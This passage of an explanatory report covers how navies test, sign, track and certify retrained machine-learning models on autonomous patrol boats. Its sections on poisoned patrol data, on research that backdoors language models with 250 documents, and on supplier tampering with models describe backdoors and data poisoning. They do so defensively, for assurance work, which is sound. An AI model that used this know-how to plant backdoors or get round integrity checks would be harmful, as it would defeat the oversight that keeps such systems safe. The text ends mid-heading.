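The navy can also test the new model on the boats in a shadow trial, in which it receives the same live images as the old model but the steering program does not use its reports. A month-long trial on all ten boats gives 1,667 hours and about 83 encounters at no extra risk of collision, as long as running the new model does not slow the old one down.

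In a shadow trial, unlike a replay of old recordings, the model runs on the boats' own computers, in this month's weather, on images that nobody could have trained it on. False alarms are common enough to measure well in a month. When the models disagree, at least one must be wrong, so analysts can review those moments instead of the whole patrol.

Encounters are harder to score. Suppose the old model reports a kayak at 400 metres, the boat turns at 350, and the new model has reported nothing by then. The new model might have reported the kayak at 300 metres, still in time for the boat to turn, but the boat has already turned away. The better the old model is at detecting obstacles early, the less of each approach remains for judging the new one. A new learned steering policy is even harder to judge this way, because its own actions would have changed what happened next.

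### Releasing to a few boats first

After a shadow trial, the navy can give the new release control of one boat, then a few, then the whole fleet. This limits the harm from a bad release, but it is a weak test. One boat has about eight encounters a month. If the new release fails in one encounter out of five, the chance of seeing at least one failure in that month is 83 per cent. If it fails in one out of 50, which is ten times the limit, the chance is only 15 per cent. Starting that second release on one boat instead of ten would still reduce the average number of dangerous failures in its first month from 1.7 to 0.17.

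Near misses and guard activations give earlier warnings. They are easier to interpret if half the fleet keeps the old release, because both halves then meet the same weather and traffic. But the counts are small. If the five boats with the new release had eight near misses in a month and the other five had four, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven 39 per cent of the time.

The navy could also stage the release by operating conditions instead of by boat. It might first let the new release steer only in daylight and clear weather, and keep the old one for night and fog until the new one has passed its trials in those conditions. That would protect the boats from the loss in night fog described above.

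Staging each release for a month in shadow and another on one boat would delay it by two months for the rest of the fleet. With monthly updates, the fleet would be running several releases at once, and the navy would need records of which boat ran which version and when. Releasing every three months would be simpler and would give each version 5,000 hours of use, enough to rule out rates above six failures in 10,000 hours, but the boats would wait longer for a fix if smugglers found a hull that the camera misses.

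### The retesting rule in Directive 3000.09

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems to be retested after a change. It excludes unarmed vehicles, so it would apply to boats like these only if a US force armed them.

Under the directive, the military departments must test weapon systems realistically, including "any changes to the system" after the initial operational test. On a plain reading, that includes every retrained model. The departments must also monitor for changes in a weapon's design or surroundings that call for further testing, to stay confident that it will avoid unintended engagements and resist interference. DOT&E oversees the standards for testing changes and sets the standards for collecting data after fielding. If a change takes the weapon outside what senior officials approved,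 the weapon also needs their approval again.

These parts of the directive do not specify how much testing a small change needs. After each update, a programme could repeat the full operational test or run the new model on last month's images, and describe either as a test of the change.

The directive may soon change. The Congressional Research Service (2026) dates the latest update to January 2023. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 required the defence secretary to issue a new version within 90 days, by 3 September, and review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending in July, and the department does not appear to have published a replacement since. CSIS wants the new version to treat software that selects targets as a weapon system in its own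 right. If the department agreed, the retesting rule would presumably apply to software that developers update far more often than a missile or a drone.

Guidance for buying software is less definite. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, followed an invented AI programme and an invented conventional one through the planning stage of the Pentagon's main process for acquiring software. They found that policies consistently supported modular software and general cybersecurity, but gave weak or no guidance on training data, tracing models, deciding when to retrain and managing drift. Supplementary documents filled some of the gaps, but staff had to find and interpret them. The policies dated from November 2025 or earlier, before Instruction 8430.01 added its requirements for benchmarks and monitoring.

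### The X-62A flights and Project AMMO

Two US projects have changed military software quickly, and both published more about speed than about safety. One involves the X-62A, a modified F-16 that learned controllers have flown with safety pilots on board. DARPA announced in 2024 that between December 2022 and September 2023 the team made 21 test flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. The flights included dogfights against a crewed F-16.

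According to DARPA, the team began with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to attacking ones, and the safety pilots did not have to switch off the AI during the dogfights. This is encouraging but limited evidence. Even if a single version had flown all 21 flights without a pilot having to step in, the chance of a pilot having to do so on the next flight could still be as high as 13 per cent. Because the software kept changing, the flights are even weaker evidence about the final version. In its announcement, DARPA gave no failure rate and did not explain what the team retested between sorties. The flights were acceptable because trained pilots could take over, but an uncrewed boat has no one aboard to do so.

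Project AMMO concerns the models that US Navy underwater vehicles use to recognise targets such as mines. The Navy ran it with the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology. ExecutiveBiz reported that five companies agreed in autumn 2022 to build prototype tools for modifying, tracking and redeploying the models, and later moved towards production. At an exercise in autumn 2023, the Navy cut update time by 97 per cent, from six months to a few days, according to Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs*.

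The figures roughly match those from one of the suppliers, Domino Data Lab. *What the Navy AI and Data Strategy Asks of Defense Programs*, published by the company, reports that deployment time fell from six months to six days, also a cut of about 97 per cent. It separately reports that retraining time fell from 12 months to six days. The company has an interest in reporting a large improvement, and the two accounts may define an update differently.

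A naval officer quoted by Verdict said that the developers had trained the new models against "an expanded threat environment", and another credited the project with improving the Navy's ability to detect targets. However, the published figures measure time, not how many mines the models found before and after retraining, or how many the new models missed that the old ones had found. The Navy may have such results and good reason to keep them secret, since an enemy could use them to choose which mines to lay.

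Faster updates make the shortage of evidence worse. If the patrol boats received a new model every six days, each release would run for about 330 hours and meet 16 or 17 small craft on a collision course. Even a release with no failures would rule out only rates above nine failures per 1,000 hours, about 90 times the limit. Updates to mine hunters are easier to test, because a navy can lay dummy mines at known positions and run the old and new models over the same field. The test would show which mines the update newly detects and which it newly misses, and a field near the base could give results within days.

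## How is the fielded software shown to be the software that was assessed?

Test results for a release of the patrol boats' model are useful only if the boats run that release. Several people and machines handle an update after a patrol supplies new images and before a boat uses the retrained model. Suppose the developers are preparing release 8.

| Step | What can go wrong | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
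| Staff collect and label images from the patrols | Someone alters an image or gives it the wrong label | Dataset records that show who labelled each image |
| Developers train the model | Nobody records a changed setting | Automatic logs and a repeat of the training run |
| Developers send the file to the depot | Another file takes its place | Hashes and signatures |
| Engineers convert the model for the boats' chip | The smaller version misses craft that the original found | Equivalence tests |
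| Technicians install the release on ten boats | Some boats keep the old one | A register of what each boat runs, and a way to go back |

Engineers call this work configuration control.

### Hashes and signatures

A hash is a short code calculated from a file. If testers record the hash of the file they assessed, the depot can calculate the hash of the file it received and compare the two. SHA-256, a common standard, always produces a hash of 256 bits. Changing one parameter in the model changes about half of those bits, and the standard is designed to make it infeasible to construct a second file with the same hash.

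This comparison fails if an intruder replaces both the file and the recorded hash. A digital signature prevents that, because the signer calculates it from the hash with a secret key and each boat checks it with the matching public key. But if only the developers sign, the boats will accept a release that the testers rejected. The navy could require a second signature, which the testers add once they have assessed the file.

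The signatures have to cover everything that affects the model's behaviour. The boats' model reports only detections that score above 0.50. If a technician raises that threshold to 0.60 in a settings file, the parameter file's hash will still match, but the boat will report fewer craft. The program that resizes camera images and the chip's software libraries can also change the results. The navy should therefore sign a list of hashes for all these files.

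Old signatures remain valid, so an intruder could install last year's model, which may have a weakness that smugglers know about. To prevent this, each boat could reject any release older than the one it runs unless it receives a newly signed order that names the boat and the release. The exception is there because the navy might need to return to release 7 if release 8 turned out badly.

The Department of Defense's *Operational and Live Fire Test and Evaluation of Software* (2024) includes digital signing among the checks on a software production line. It also requires testing the production line itself against realistic threats. This is sensible because an intruder who controls the computer that signs releases can put a valid signature on any software.

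### Records of data and training

For each release, developers can store a hash of every image and label, plus one hash of the whole list. If someone later deletes 200 pictures of grey kayaks, the overall hash changes, and developers can compare the lists to find which pictures are missing. Hashes cannot reveal a label that was already wrong when it was stored, but a record of who labelled each image helps. If developers discover that one labeller marked kayaks as driftwood, they can find all of that person's labels and every release that used them.

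Developers also need to record training settings. Suppose one raises the penalty for false alarms without recording the change. Release 8 then gives fewer false alarms but misses more kayaks in fog. The testers may notice the extra misses, but the developers will probably look for the cause in the new images. Automatically logging the code, settings, software versions and random starting values avoids this confusion.

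The navy can check such a log by repeating the work. In a reproducible build, two teams use separate computers to turn the same source code into a program. If the two files match bit for bit, tampering on only one of the computers cannot have altered the result. Repeated training runs normally produce different results, but developers can make them match by using the same type of processor and fixing the random numbers and the order of the calculations, though this usually slows training.

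Where an exact match is impractical, testers can compare behaviour. Suppose two models trained separately on the same data normally give different answers for 60 of the 3,000 craft in the test set. If a model rebuilt from the log differs from release 8 on 300 craft, the log is probably wrong or incomplete. A difference on about 60 is reassuring but not conclusive, because a backdoor that responds to one rare marking might not affect any of the test images.

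### Equivalence after conversion

Training computers often store each parameter as a 32-bit number. A small onboard chip may use 8-bit whole numbers instead, which take a quarter of the memory. To convert a layer of the network, engineers choose a step size *s* and replace each parameter *w* with the nearest multiple of it:

*w* ≈ *s* × *q*, where *q* is a whole number from −127 to 127.

If the largest parameter in the layer is 2.54, the step size is 0.02. A parameter of 0.014 becomes 0.02, and one of 0.006 becomes 0. No parameter changes by more than 0.01, and many of the errors cancel out. But a kayak that used to score 0.52 may now score 0.49, just below the threshold for a report.

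The converted file has a different hash, so testers must sign it separately and compare its behaviour with the original's. Suppose the original finds 2,940 of the 3,000 craft. The converted model misses nine of those but finds three others, for a total of 2,934. The loss is 0.2 percentage points, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a loss of 0.43 points to a gain of 0.03. If the navy decided beforehand to accept a loss of up to 0.5 points, the converted model passes.

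The navy also needs a separate limit for each dangerous condition, as it does when comparing releases. If six of the nine newly missed craft are in night fog, the detection rate there falls from 90 to 80 per cent. New misses are likely to cluster in such conditions, because faint objects tend to score close to the threshold.

Testers do not need labels to find disagreements between the two versions, so they can use as many patrol recordings as they like. If they found no disagreement in 30,000 independent scenes, they could be 95 per cent confident that the versions disagree in fewer than one scene in 10,000. They could also avoid most of the problem by running the converted file on the boats' chip in all their tests. Equivalence would then matter only for results from the original version, such as simulator runs on office computers.

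### Which boat runs which release

If 2 per cent of installations fail without anyone noticing, all ten boats have the right release in only 82 per cent of months. In about two months a year, at least one boat runs the wrong one. The navy would then credit about 167 hours and eight encounters to a release that did not produce them.

A register that relies on technicians' notes would contain the same mistakes. It is safer for each boat to calculate the hash of its software at start-up and send it to the depot. To prevent an intruder from replaying an old, correct answer, the depot first sends the boat a random number, and a protected chip on the boat signs the number and the hash together. The register also needs dates, since a boat on a six-week patrol may properly be running last month's release.

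Each boat should keep the previous release on board so that it can revert without a satellite link. Reverting the software does not undo other changes made since that release. For example, if technicians fitted a new camera along with release 8, nobody has tested release 7 with that camera. The navy must also restore anything engineers tuned to the newer model, such as the calibration of the detector for unfamiliar images.

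### Poisoned data from patrols

Hashes protect an image once a boat has recorded it, but an opponent can influence what the camera sees. Patrol images are valuable for retraining because they show current traffic, but that traffic may include smugglers who know that the navy retrains its model every month. If the smugglers can affect what the boats photograph and how staff label it, they can affect the next model, even though the images are real recordings with valid hashes. Tests would probably reveal a general loss of accuracy but could easily miss a backdoor that responds only to a particular marking.

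An experiment suggests that an attacker may need very little data to poison a language model. Researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and the AI company Anthropic trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (Souly, Rando and colleagues, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, 2025). They added documents meant to make the models produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. With 250 such documents, the attack worked at every size, even though the largest model learned from more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The documents were about 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training text.

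The number may be very different for a model that detects boats in images, and producing gibberish is a simpler effect than hiding one type of craft. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a large amount of good data will dilute a little bad data. A patrol boat recording ten images a second collects 250 in 25 seconds.

Good records make poisoning harder to carry out and easier to repair. The navy can limit how many training images come from any one place or day, and check their labels against radar. Developers can train one model with the latest patrol images and another without them, then examine where their outputs differ. Testers should also rely on images from trials the navy staged, which an opponent has less chance to influence. If the navy discovers in October that someone poisoned the data from a July patrol, the dataset records will show which releases used it and how far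 back the boats' software needs to be rolled.

### Instruction 8430.01 on software evidence

US forces now have to collect much of this evidence. DoW Instruction 8430.01, which also contains the telemetry rule, requires all software on DoW networks and systems to have machine-readable evidence of its components, build integrity and security. The list of components, called a software bill of materials, has to include third-party components and anything they depend on, so that staff can quickly find every system affected by a newly discovered flaw. For the patrol boats, it would include the library that decodes camera images.

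The department also requires a cryptographic record of custody, as well as provenance, which it defines as "a verifiable history of the software's origin and build process". Its rules on signatures and reproducible builds are looser. Officials must consider whether third-party software has such protections, but they are not required to reject software without them. Software must also meet resilience requirements, including the ability to roll back and recover.

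Software teams must keep a record of the "models, versions, and significant datasets used to generate or test software". This clearly covers an AI coding assistant and the data that testers use. It may not cover the images that trained the patrol boats' model, because those images produced a component of the software rather than its code. However, the stated purpose includes tracing "AI-driven components", which suggests that the images are covered. "Significant" is also open to interpretation. A batch of 250 images would look insignificant among hundreds of thousands, but it might still have an important effect on the model.

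The rules on AI-generated code are more definite. A person must review and approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical or security-critical functions. Developers must treat generated code as unverified and run security tests on it like those for handwritten code. They also remain fully accountable for it. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, took this to suggest that staff could face consequences if things go badly.

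Human review suits some parts of the boats' software better than others. If an AI tool changes the steering program to wait for two detections instead of three, a reviewer can read the new line and ask for tests of its effects. Reviewers can't check a retrained camera model by reading it, so its approval has to be based on tests of its behaviour.

### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

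Signatures can show that a model came from its supplier, but the buyer must still decide whether to trust that supplier. In 2026 this question reached the US courts in a dispute between the Department of War and Anthropic. Anthropic's Claude is a large language model, very different from the boats' detector, but the arguments about a supplier's control apply to both.

According to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms prohibited using it for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, which the company thought Claude could not yet carry out reliably. The Department of War wanted permission for all lawful uses. Anthropic refused, and on 3 March War Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk.

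The department set out its reasons in a four-page memorandum. It argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during military operations, that the model could degrade as the company introduced new data, and that it might contain hidden biases or backdoors. It also objected to Anthropic's statements to the press and said that the company had demanded a role in approving operational decisions. A senior official later said that Anthropic had offered exceptions to its terms, but that the department would have had to call the company in real time to get them.

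The government did not rebut the evidence Anthropic gave in reply. Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once it has delivered it. The model does not change on its own. An update replaces it with a new model, which the department and its cloud providers test before approving. The restrictions on use existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

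The government then backed away from its argument about backdoor access. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, but still said it could not trust Anthropic to protect the integrity of its models. On 27 August the court ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. It also found that the department had broken the procurement law it relied on, although the department remained free to choose its suppliers.

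*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) argues that the court gave too little weight to the military's position. If the supplier of a critical AI system reserves control over lawful uses, commanders cannot be sure the system will be available when they need it. Thayer, a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute, had filed a brief supporting the government in the other case.

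That case concerned a parallel designation under a different law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. On 25 September 2026, two of the three appeal judges upheld the designation in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The majority considered it the secretary's responsibility to balance the risks of new technology, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

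On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in November. Morse thought a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed similar rulings before (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

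The department fears that a supplier could change a model during an operation or tamper with the next version, and the technical evidence addresses the first fear better than the second. If the government holds the model file, nobody at the supplier can change it during an operation, and a hash would reveal a substitution. This protection doesn't apply if the supplier runs the model on its own computers and the military only sends it questions. Tampering with the next version is harder to rule out, because the supplier decides how to train it and testers might miss a backdoor. But this risk exists with every supplier of trained models, so it is weak evidence against any particular one.

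The government also told the California court that its designation would not stop contractors from using Claude to write software for military systems, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. There is some technical basis for treating the code a model writes differently from the model itself, since people can inspect the code but not the meaning of the model's parameters.

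A navy can depend less on a supplier if its contracts give it ownership of the patrol boats' training data, code and logs, because another company can then train the next release. The boats can keep using the last assessed release in the meantime, although it will gradually become less suited to current traffic.

### Why a valid signature is not evidence of safety

Suppose assessors are 90 per cent confident that release 8 meets the navy's limit, and think there is a 2 per cent chance that a given boat is running something else. If they assume that any other software would fail to meet the limit, their confidence that the boat's software meets it is 0.98 × 0.90, or about 88 per cent. If a reliable check then confirms that the boat is running release 8, their confidence rises to 90 per cent.

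Further checks of where release 8 came from cannot raise confidence in its safety above what the assessment established, because an unsafe release would have equally valid hashes, signatures and training logs. If the model finds only 44 of the 60 craft in night fog, perfect configuration control means that all ten boats have the same weakness.

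## How does the evidence become a decision to field, restrict or withdraw?

Before ten boats go to sea with release 8, someone has to judge whether the test results, patrol logs and signatures justify sending them. An assurance case sets out the reasoning for that judgement. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) divide it into claims about the system, evidence that supports them, and arguments for why the evidence is enough. A claim without support is an assumption. Engineers usually call an assurance case about safety a safety case.

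### A short case for the patrol boats

The navy's main claim is that boats with release 8 and the guard have at most one dangerous failure per 10,000 hours. Four smaller claims support it.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. A boat meets at most 500 small craft on a collision course in 10,000 hours | Radar logs from earlier patrols |
| 2. The model reports the craft in time in at least 96 per cent of encounters | 91 staged approaches without a miss |
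| 3. When the model fails, the guard stops the boat at least 95 per cent of the time | 72 approaches with the boat told to hold course, in which the guard always stopped it |
| 4. Every boat runs release 8 | Signed hashes that the boats send at start-up |

The argument is the multiplication that justified adding the guard: 500 × 0.04 × 0.05 = 1.

Bloomfield and colleagues use the term "defeater" for a reason to doubt a claim. Suppose a reviewer notices that all 72 guard approaches used bright dinghies on calm water. This undercuts claim 3 without showing that it is false. The navy therefore runs 20 more approaches towards a low kayak in night fog. The guard stops the boat in only 12, which rebuts the claim for those conditions.

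The result also means that the main claim fails. The boats have about ten encounters in night fog per 10,000 hours. Release 8 missed 16 of the 60 craft in the night-fog images, or 27 per cent, and the guard now fails 40 per cent of the time. If a craft missed in one image is missed throughout the approach, night fog causes 10 × 0.27 × 0.4, or about 1.1, dangerous failures per 10,000 hours. That exceeds the limit even without counting the other 490 encounters.

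The navy could go back to release 7, which missed only six of the 60 craft, or it could keep release 8 and order the boats not to sail into night fog. Fog sometimes forms while a boat is out, so suppose the order cuts these encounters from ten to two. Night fog then accounts for about 0.2 dangerous failures, and the other encounters must cause no more than 0.8, so the model has to succeed in about 97 per cent of them instead of 96. Showing this takes about 113 approaches without a miss instead of 91. Keeping release 8 under this restriction would therefore require two or three more nights of trials.

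### AMLAS, stage by stage

AMLAS, the University of York's method, produces a safety case for a learned component during development. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) illustrates its six stages with a model that detects stop signs for a self-driving car.

| Stage | What the team does | Stop-sign example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Works out what the system needs from the component, and where | Detect a stop sign in 95 per cent of video frames taken within 80 metres of it |
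| 2. Requirements | Turns that need into measurable requirements on the model | Reach a score of 0.90, including in rain, fog and glare |
| 3. Data | Specifies, collects and checks the data | Remove German signs that British roads do not have, and add synthetic rain |
| 4. Learning | Trains candidate models and records each design choice | Choose the candidate with the best balance of missed and false signs |
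| 5. Verification | Tests the model on difficult data that developers have not used | Add fog until the model no longer meets the requirement |
| 6. Deployment | Checks the model on its real hardware and plans how to monitor it | Repeat the tests after converting the model for a smaller computer |

Each stage comes with an argument pattern, a diagram with blanks that the team fills in with its own claims and evidence. The patterns use Goal Structuring Notation, a standard way of drawing assurance cases in which claims are called "goals" and items of evidence are called "solutions". After a failure at one stage, the team returns to an earlier one. For example, if the model fails in thick fog at stage 5, the team may need to change the requirement or collect more foggy images.

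In stage 3, the team checks that the data are relevant to the operating domain, accurately labelled, balanced between types of object, and complete. Completeness is the hardest, because the team has to find images for every combination of conditions that could occur. The example lists six features, such as rain and damage to the sign, each with three or four levels, which gives 1,728 possible combinations. The data for stage 5 need not be balanced, because testers deliberately choose more of the hard cases.

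The example also shows how a requirement for the road can lose its meaning when it is turned into a requirement for the model. The score in stage 2 is mean average precision, which combines missed signs, false reports and errors of position. Paterson and colleagues warn that a single number can rarely define safe performance, but their example uses one. A team that checked the 95 per cent in stage 1 by pooling all the frames could also pass a detector that finds 19 of 20 signs in every frame but never finds the twentieth.

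Teams have applied AMLAS to a wildfire alarm, emergency braking for pedestrians and a program that recommends doses for patients with sepsis. When doctors began using a prostate cancer tool assessed with AMLAS, they found that it sometimes gave the right diagnosis but marked too little of the diseased tissue. The designers had not listed this hazard, so the team returned to its hazard analysis. These studies are good evidence that engineers can use the method, but they do not compare accident rates with and without it. Paterson and colleagues still consider it an open question how to set precise safety metrics or justify the choice of data. AMLAS is mainly for supervised learning, and it covers only the component, so the navy would need a separate argument for the whole boat.

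### The Adelard templates

Bloomfield and colleagues at Adelard, a London consultancy, wrote their templates for Dstl. The templates cover requirements, hazard analysis, monitors, learned sensors and change over time. They are less prescriptive than AMLAS, and Adelard expected users to adapt the arguments. For each argument, it listed likely defeaters and possible answers to them.

The monitor template splits the safety argument for a learned sensor into claims about the sensor, the guards that check it, and the recovery action that follows an alarm. One guard monitors the environment, another the model's internal health, and a third the model's behaviour. The most important claim justifies combining the others, because parts that share a camera, for example, can fail together. Adelard also recommends keeping machine learning out of the guards, since they need more assurance than the sensor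 does.

The benefit of combining sensors also depends on whether their errors are independent. If they were, five sensors that each find 90 per cent of objects would find 99.1 per cent by majority vote. But all five could miss an object that was absent from their training data. Adelard asks for evidence of independence, or at least of a limit on how far the errors coincide.

The template has three main claims about change over time: the agreed changes are the right ones, developers have made and deployed them correctly, and the organisation can handle further changes. The first requires a study of what each change could affect and of the risk of leaving the system as it is. Evidence for the second includes regression tests, a gradual release and an updated, newly signed safety case. The third covers everything from responding immediately to an attack to adapting to new laws years later. One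 defeater on Adelard's list, that changes may come too often for the process to handle, applies directly to the patrol boats. The suggested answers are continuous monitoring and preset limits on how far parameters may change. Those limits would give the boats' model little protection, because small changes to many parameters can alter which kayaks it detects.

Adelard tested the templates in two workshops with experts from the Ministry of Defence, Dstl, the United States and Germany, but had not yet applied them to a specific vehicle. It had in mind an unarmed transport vehicle on reasonably good ground and an unarmed surveillance drone. It called these choices "rather modest" and said they reflected how hard learned systems are to justify. In one example of this difficulty, a self-driving car handed over control 110 times in 1.4 million miles. From that record, an assessor could claim only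 that the car would crash at most 89 times per million miles, compared with about two for conventional American vehicles. The limit of 89 apparently treats every handover as a crash.

### Dynamic assurance cases

People normally update an assurance case by hand, but in a dynamic assurance case software updates parts of it automatically from live data. For example, claim 1 for the patrol boats allows 500 encounters in 10,000 hours, or about 83 a month. If the radar logs show 120 in a month, the software can mark the claim as broken and recalculate the result. At that rate the boats would have 720 encounters in 10,000 hours and up to 1.4 dangerous failures, so the main claim would no longer hold, even though the model and the guard work as well as before.

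In *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases*, Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues (2017) built such a system with a method called ENTRUST. They simulated an underwater vehicle with three sensors that measure properties of the sea. The vehicle had to take at least 20 accurate measurements every 10 metres and use no more than 120 joules of energy on them. When a sensor slowed down or recovered, the vehicle's software calculated the results of 147 combinations of speed and active sensors. From those that met both requirements, it chose the one with the lowest value on a cost function. It then added the new calculation to the assurance case as evidence. If it found no suitable combination within two seconds, the vehicle had to stop.

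The main run covered 35 simulated minutes on a laptop. The software found a suitable combination after every change. With fixed settings, the vehicle would have fallen to seven measurements per 10 metres when two sensors degraded together. Calinescu and colleagues also applied ENTRUST to a currency trading system, which suggests that the method is not limited to vehicles. But they had not tested it in real-world conditions, and they assumed that the vehicle and its requirements were correct. The software could also calculate the effect of each setting from known properties of the sensors, whereas nobody has equations that predict which kayaks a retrained camera model will miss.

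*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, November 2025) proposes a more ambitious framework, in which one assurance case would cover design, operation and later changes. During operation, monitors would reopen a claim if its confidence score fell below a threshold such as 0.95. After a change, software would sort claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, and engineers would renew the evidence for the invalid and uncertain ones, taking account of cost and importance to safety.

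So far they have built only the design phase. Their example is a robot that visits four points in a nuclear store, slows down when radiation rises and stops if it becomes critical. They formally verified this behaviour in a small mathematical model of the robot, in which the part that controls its safety modes had 209 states. A software tool reran one set of checks and rewrote the matching arguments whenever someone changed the properties to be proved. Engineers still had to manually link the other checks and add the labels for later monitoring. They left the monitors, the updates after a change and any learned components for future work.

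Neither project shows that a dynamic case works for a learned system at sea. For the patrol boats, a sensible first step would be to let software withdraw permission automatically but require a person to restore it. A false alarm then reduces patrol time, but a faulty update cannot send a boat into conditions that nobody has approved. Even so, the software can only monitor claims that someone has written down, so it would not have found the incomplete tissue maps in the cancer tool.

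### Bias, invented numbers and unread arguments

Critics of assurance cases worry most about confirmation bias, because a team that sets out to argue that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is. In September 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Engineers had finished its safety case the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review of 2009 found that the safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because those involved assumed an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe anyway.

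Defenders reply that someone should argue the other side as well. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest writing a counter-case to refute the claim. For the patrol boats, a separate team could spend a week with a remotely controlled kayak trying to prove that release 8 is unsafe. This would probably have exposed the problem with bright dinghies sooner. It works only if the team does not report to the managers who want the release approved.

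Confidence figures are another weak point. Doubts about separate claims add up, as doubts about successive updates do. If assessors are 95 per cent confident in each of the boats' four claims, they can be sure of only 80 per cent confidence in all four together. With 20 such claims, the guaranteed minimum would be zero. To justify a higher figure, an assessor has to say how the doubts are related, which usually nobody knows. Assessors may be tempted to choose numbers that give an acceptable total.

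Bloomfield and colleagues accept that calculating confidence in an argument is still a research topic, and that assessors will often have to judge in words whether any serious doubt remains. Verbal judgement seems the right default. A figure based on 91 staged approaches has a clear meaning, and so does a Bayesian estimate whose starting beliefs someone can defend. A score of 0.95 for "the hazard analysis is complete" has no such basis, so setting a threshold to reopen the claim at 0.94 would mean treating a guess as a measurement.

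The last complaint is that nobody reads the result. Adelard's blank templates alone take up 135 pages. With a new case every month, the person who signs may only check that the document exists. Software that rewrites the arguments saves engineers work but could make this worse, since it can produce pages that no human has read. It would be better to give the signatory a short statement of what changed since last month, which claims the changes affect and which defeaters remain open. For release 8, the most important line would be that the guard missed eight of 20 kayaks in night fog.

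### Permitting some tasks before others

Task-based certification gives an autonomous system a separate permission for each task, based on separate evidence. Navies certify young officers in the same way, and might let an officer take a daytime watch in open water long before letting them command a ship in a crowded strait.

| Task | Evidence for release 8 | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Patrol by day in open water | Approaches by day without a miss, and matching results at sea | Permit |
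| Patrol on clear nights | Fewer approaches, with no misses | Permit at up to 15 knots |
| Patrol in night fog | Model missed 16 of 60 craft, guard missed eight of 20 | Refuse |
| Escort a ship at close range | None | Refuse until trials |

The navy gets useful work from the boats while it collects evidence for the harder tasks. It also knows which evidence supports each permission, so a bad result in fog need not end daytime patrols. But all the tasks use the same camera model, so if a trial in fog showed that the model fails to detect grey hulls at any time of day, the daytime permission would be in doubt too.

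Changing from one task to another can be dangerous. A boat permitted to operate on clear nights must be able to detect forming fog and respond safely, for example by slowing to 5 knots and alerting an operator. Testers have to try this change as well as the tasks before and after it. Retraining also affects every permission, so each one must be justified again for every monthly release, although the guard and the paired image tests can shorten the work.

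### Agreeing in advance when to withdraw

It helps to agree on the rules before an accident, because managers under pressure afterwards may find reasons to keep a system running, or withdraw a good one to be seen to act. A release that fails dangerously exactly as often as the navy allows has a 15 per cent chance of at least one such failure in a month, so the simplest rule, withdrawing a release after any dangerous failure, would repeatedly remove releases that met the navy's own limit.

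If the boats failed at the permitted rate, two failures in the same month would happen only about 1 per cent of the time. The navy could therefore respond to one failure by banning the boats from similar conditions while it investigates, and to two in a month by returning the fleet to the previous release. A boat that reports the wrong hash should go back to harbour immediately.

Rules based on early warnings can also slow the boats down unnecessarily. Sixteen near misses or nine guard activations in a month would each be a reason to slow them down, but each happens by chance in roughly 1 per cent of months or less. Over a year, a sound release policy therefore has up to about a one in five chance of at least one unnecessary slowdown. That risk is reasonable if the slowdown lasts days, but a serious drawback if the navy needs months to investigate.

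### Who decides in Britain

In British defence, named people called duty holders decide whether to accept a safety risk and are accountable for it. Defence Standard 00-056 sets the safety requirements for defence systems, and suppliers support the decision with a safety case. Bloomfield and colleagues take "acceptably safe" to mean that the system meets its safety requirements well enough for the duty holders to sign off. Usually this includes showing that the risk is tolerable and "as low as reasonably practicable". The second condition can require further reductions even when the risk is already tolerable. If a speed limit near marinas would halve the patrol boats' risk and add only a few minutes to each patrol, the duty holder should impose it even if the boats already meet the navy's target.

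A British defence safety case often has three parts, covering the requirements, the design and continued safety in service. The third is the hardest to maintain for a learned system, because monthly updates are much more frequent than the usual reviews and sign-offs.

Defence Standard 00-055 covers the safety of programmable elements, which include software. Engineers normally trace each safety requirement to the part of the software that meets it. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, engineers working with a neural network may only be able to trace a requirement to the whole network or a broad set of training data. The safety argument then has to rely more on tests.

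JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's policy on dependable AI, adds duties specific to AI. Defence organisations must appoint Responsible AI Senior Officers, who oversee how their organisations meet the policy. This makes someone responsible for asking about bias, human control and training data, but the AI officer and the duty holder may each expect the other to refuse a doubtful release.

### Senior review of US autonomous weapons

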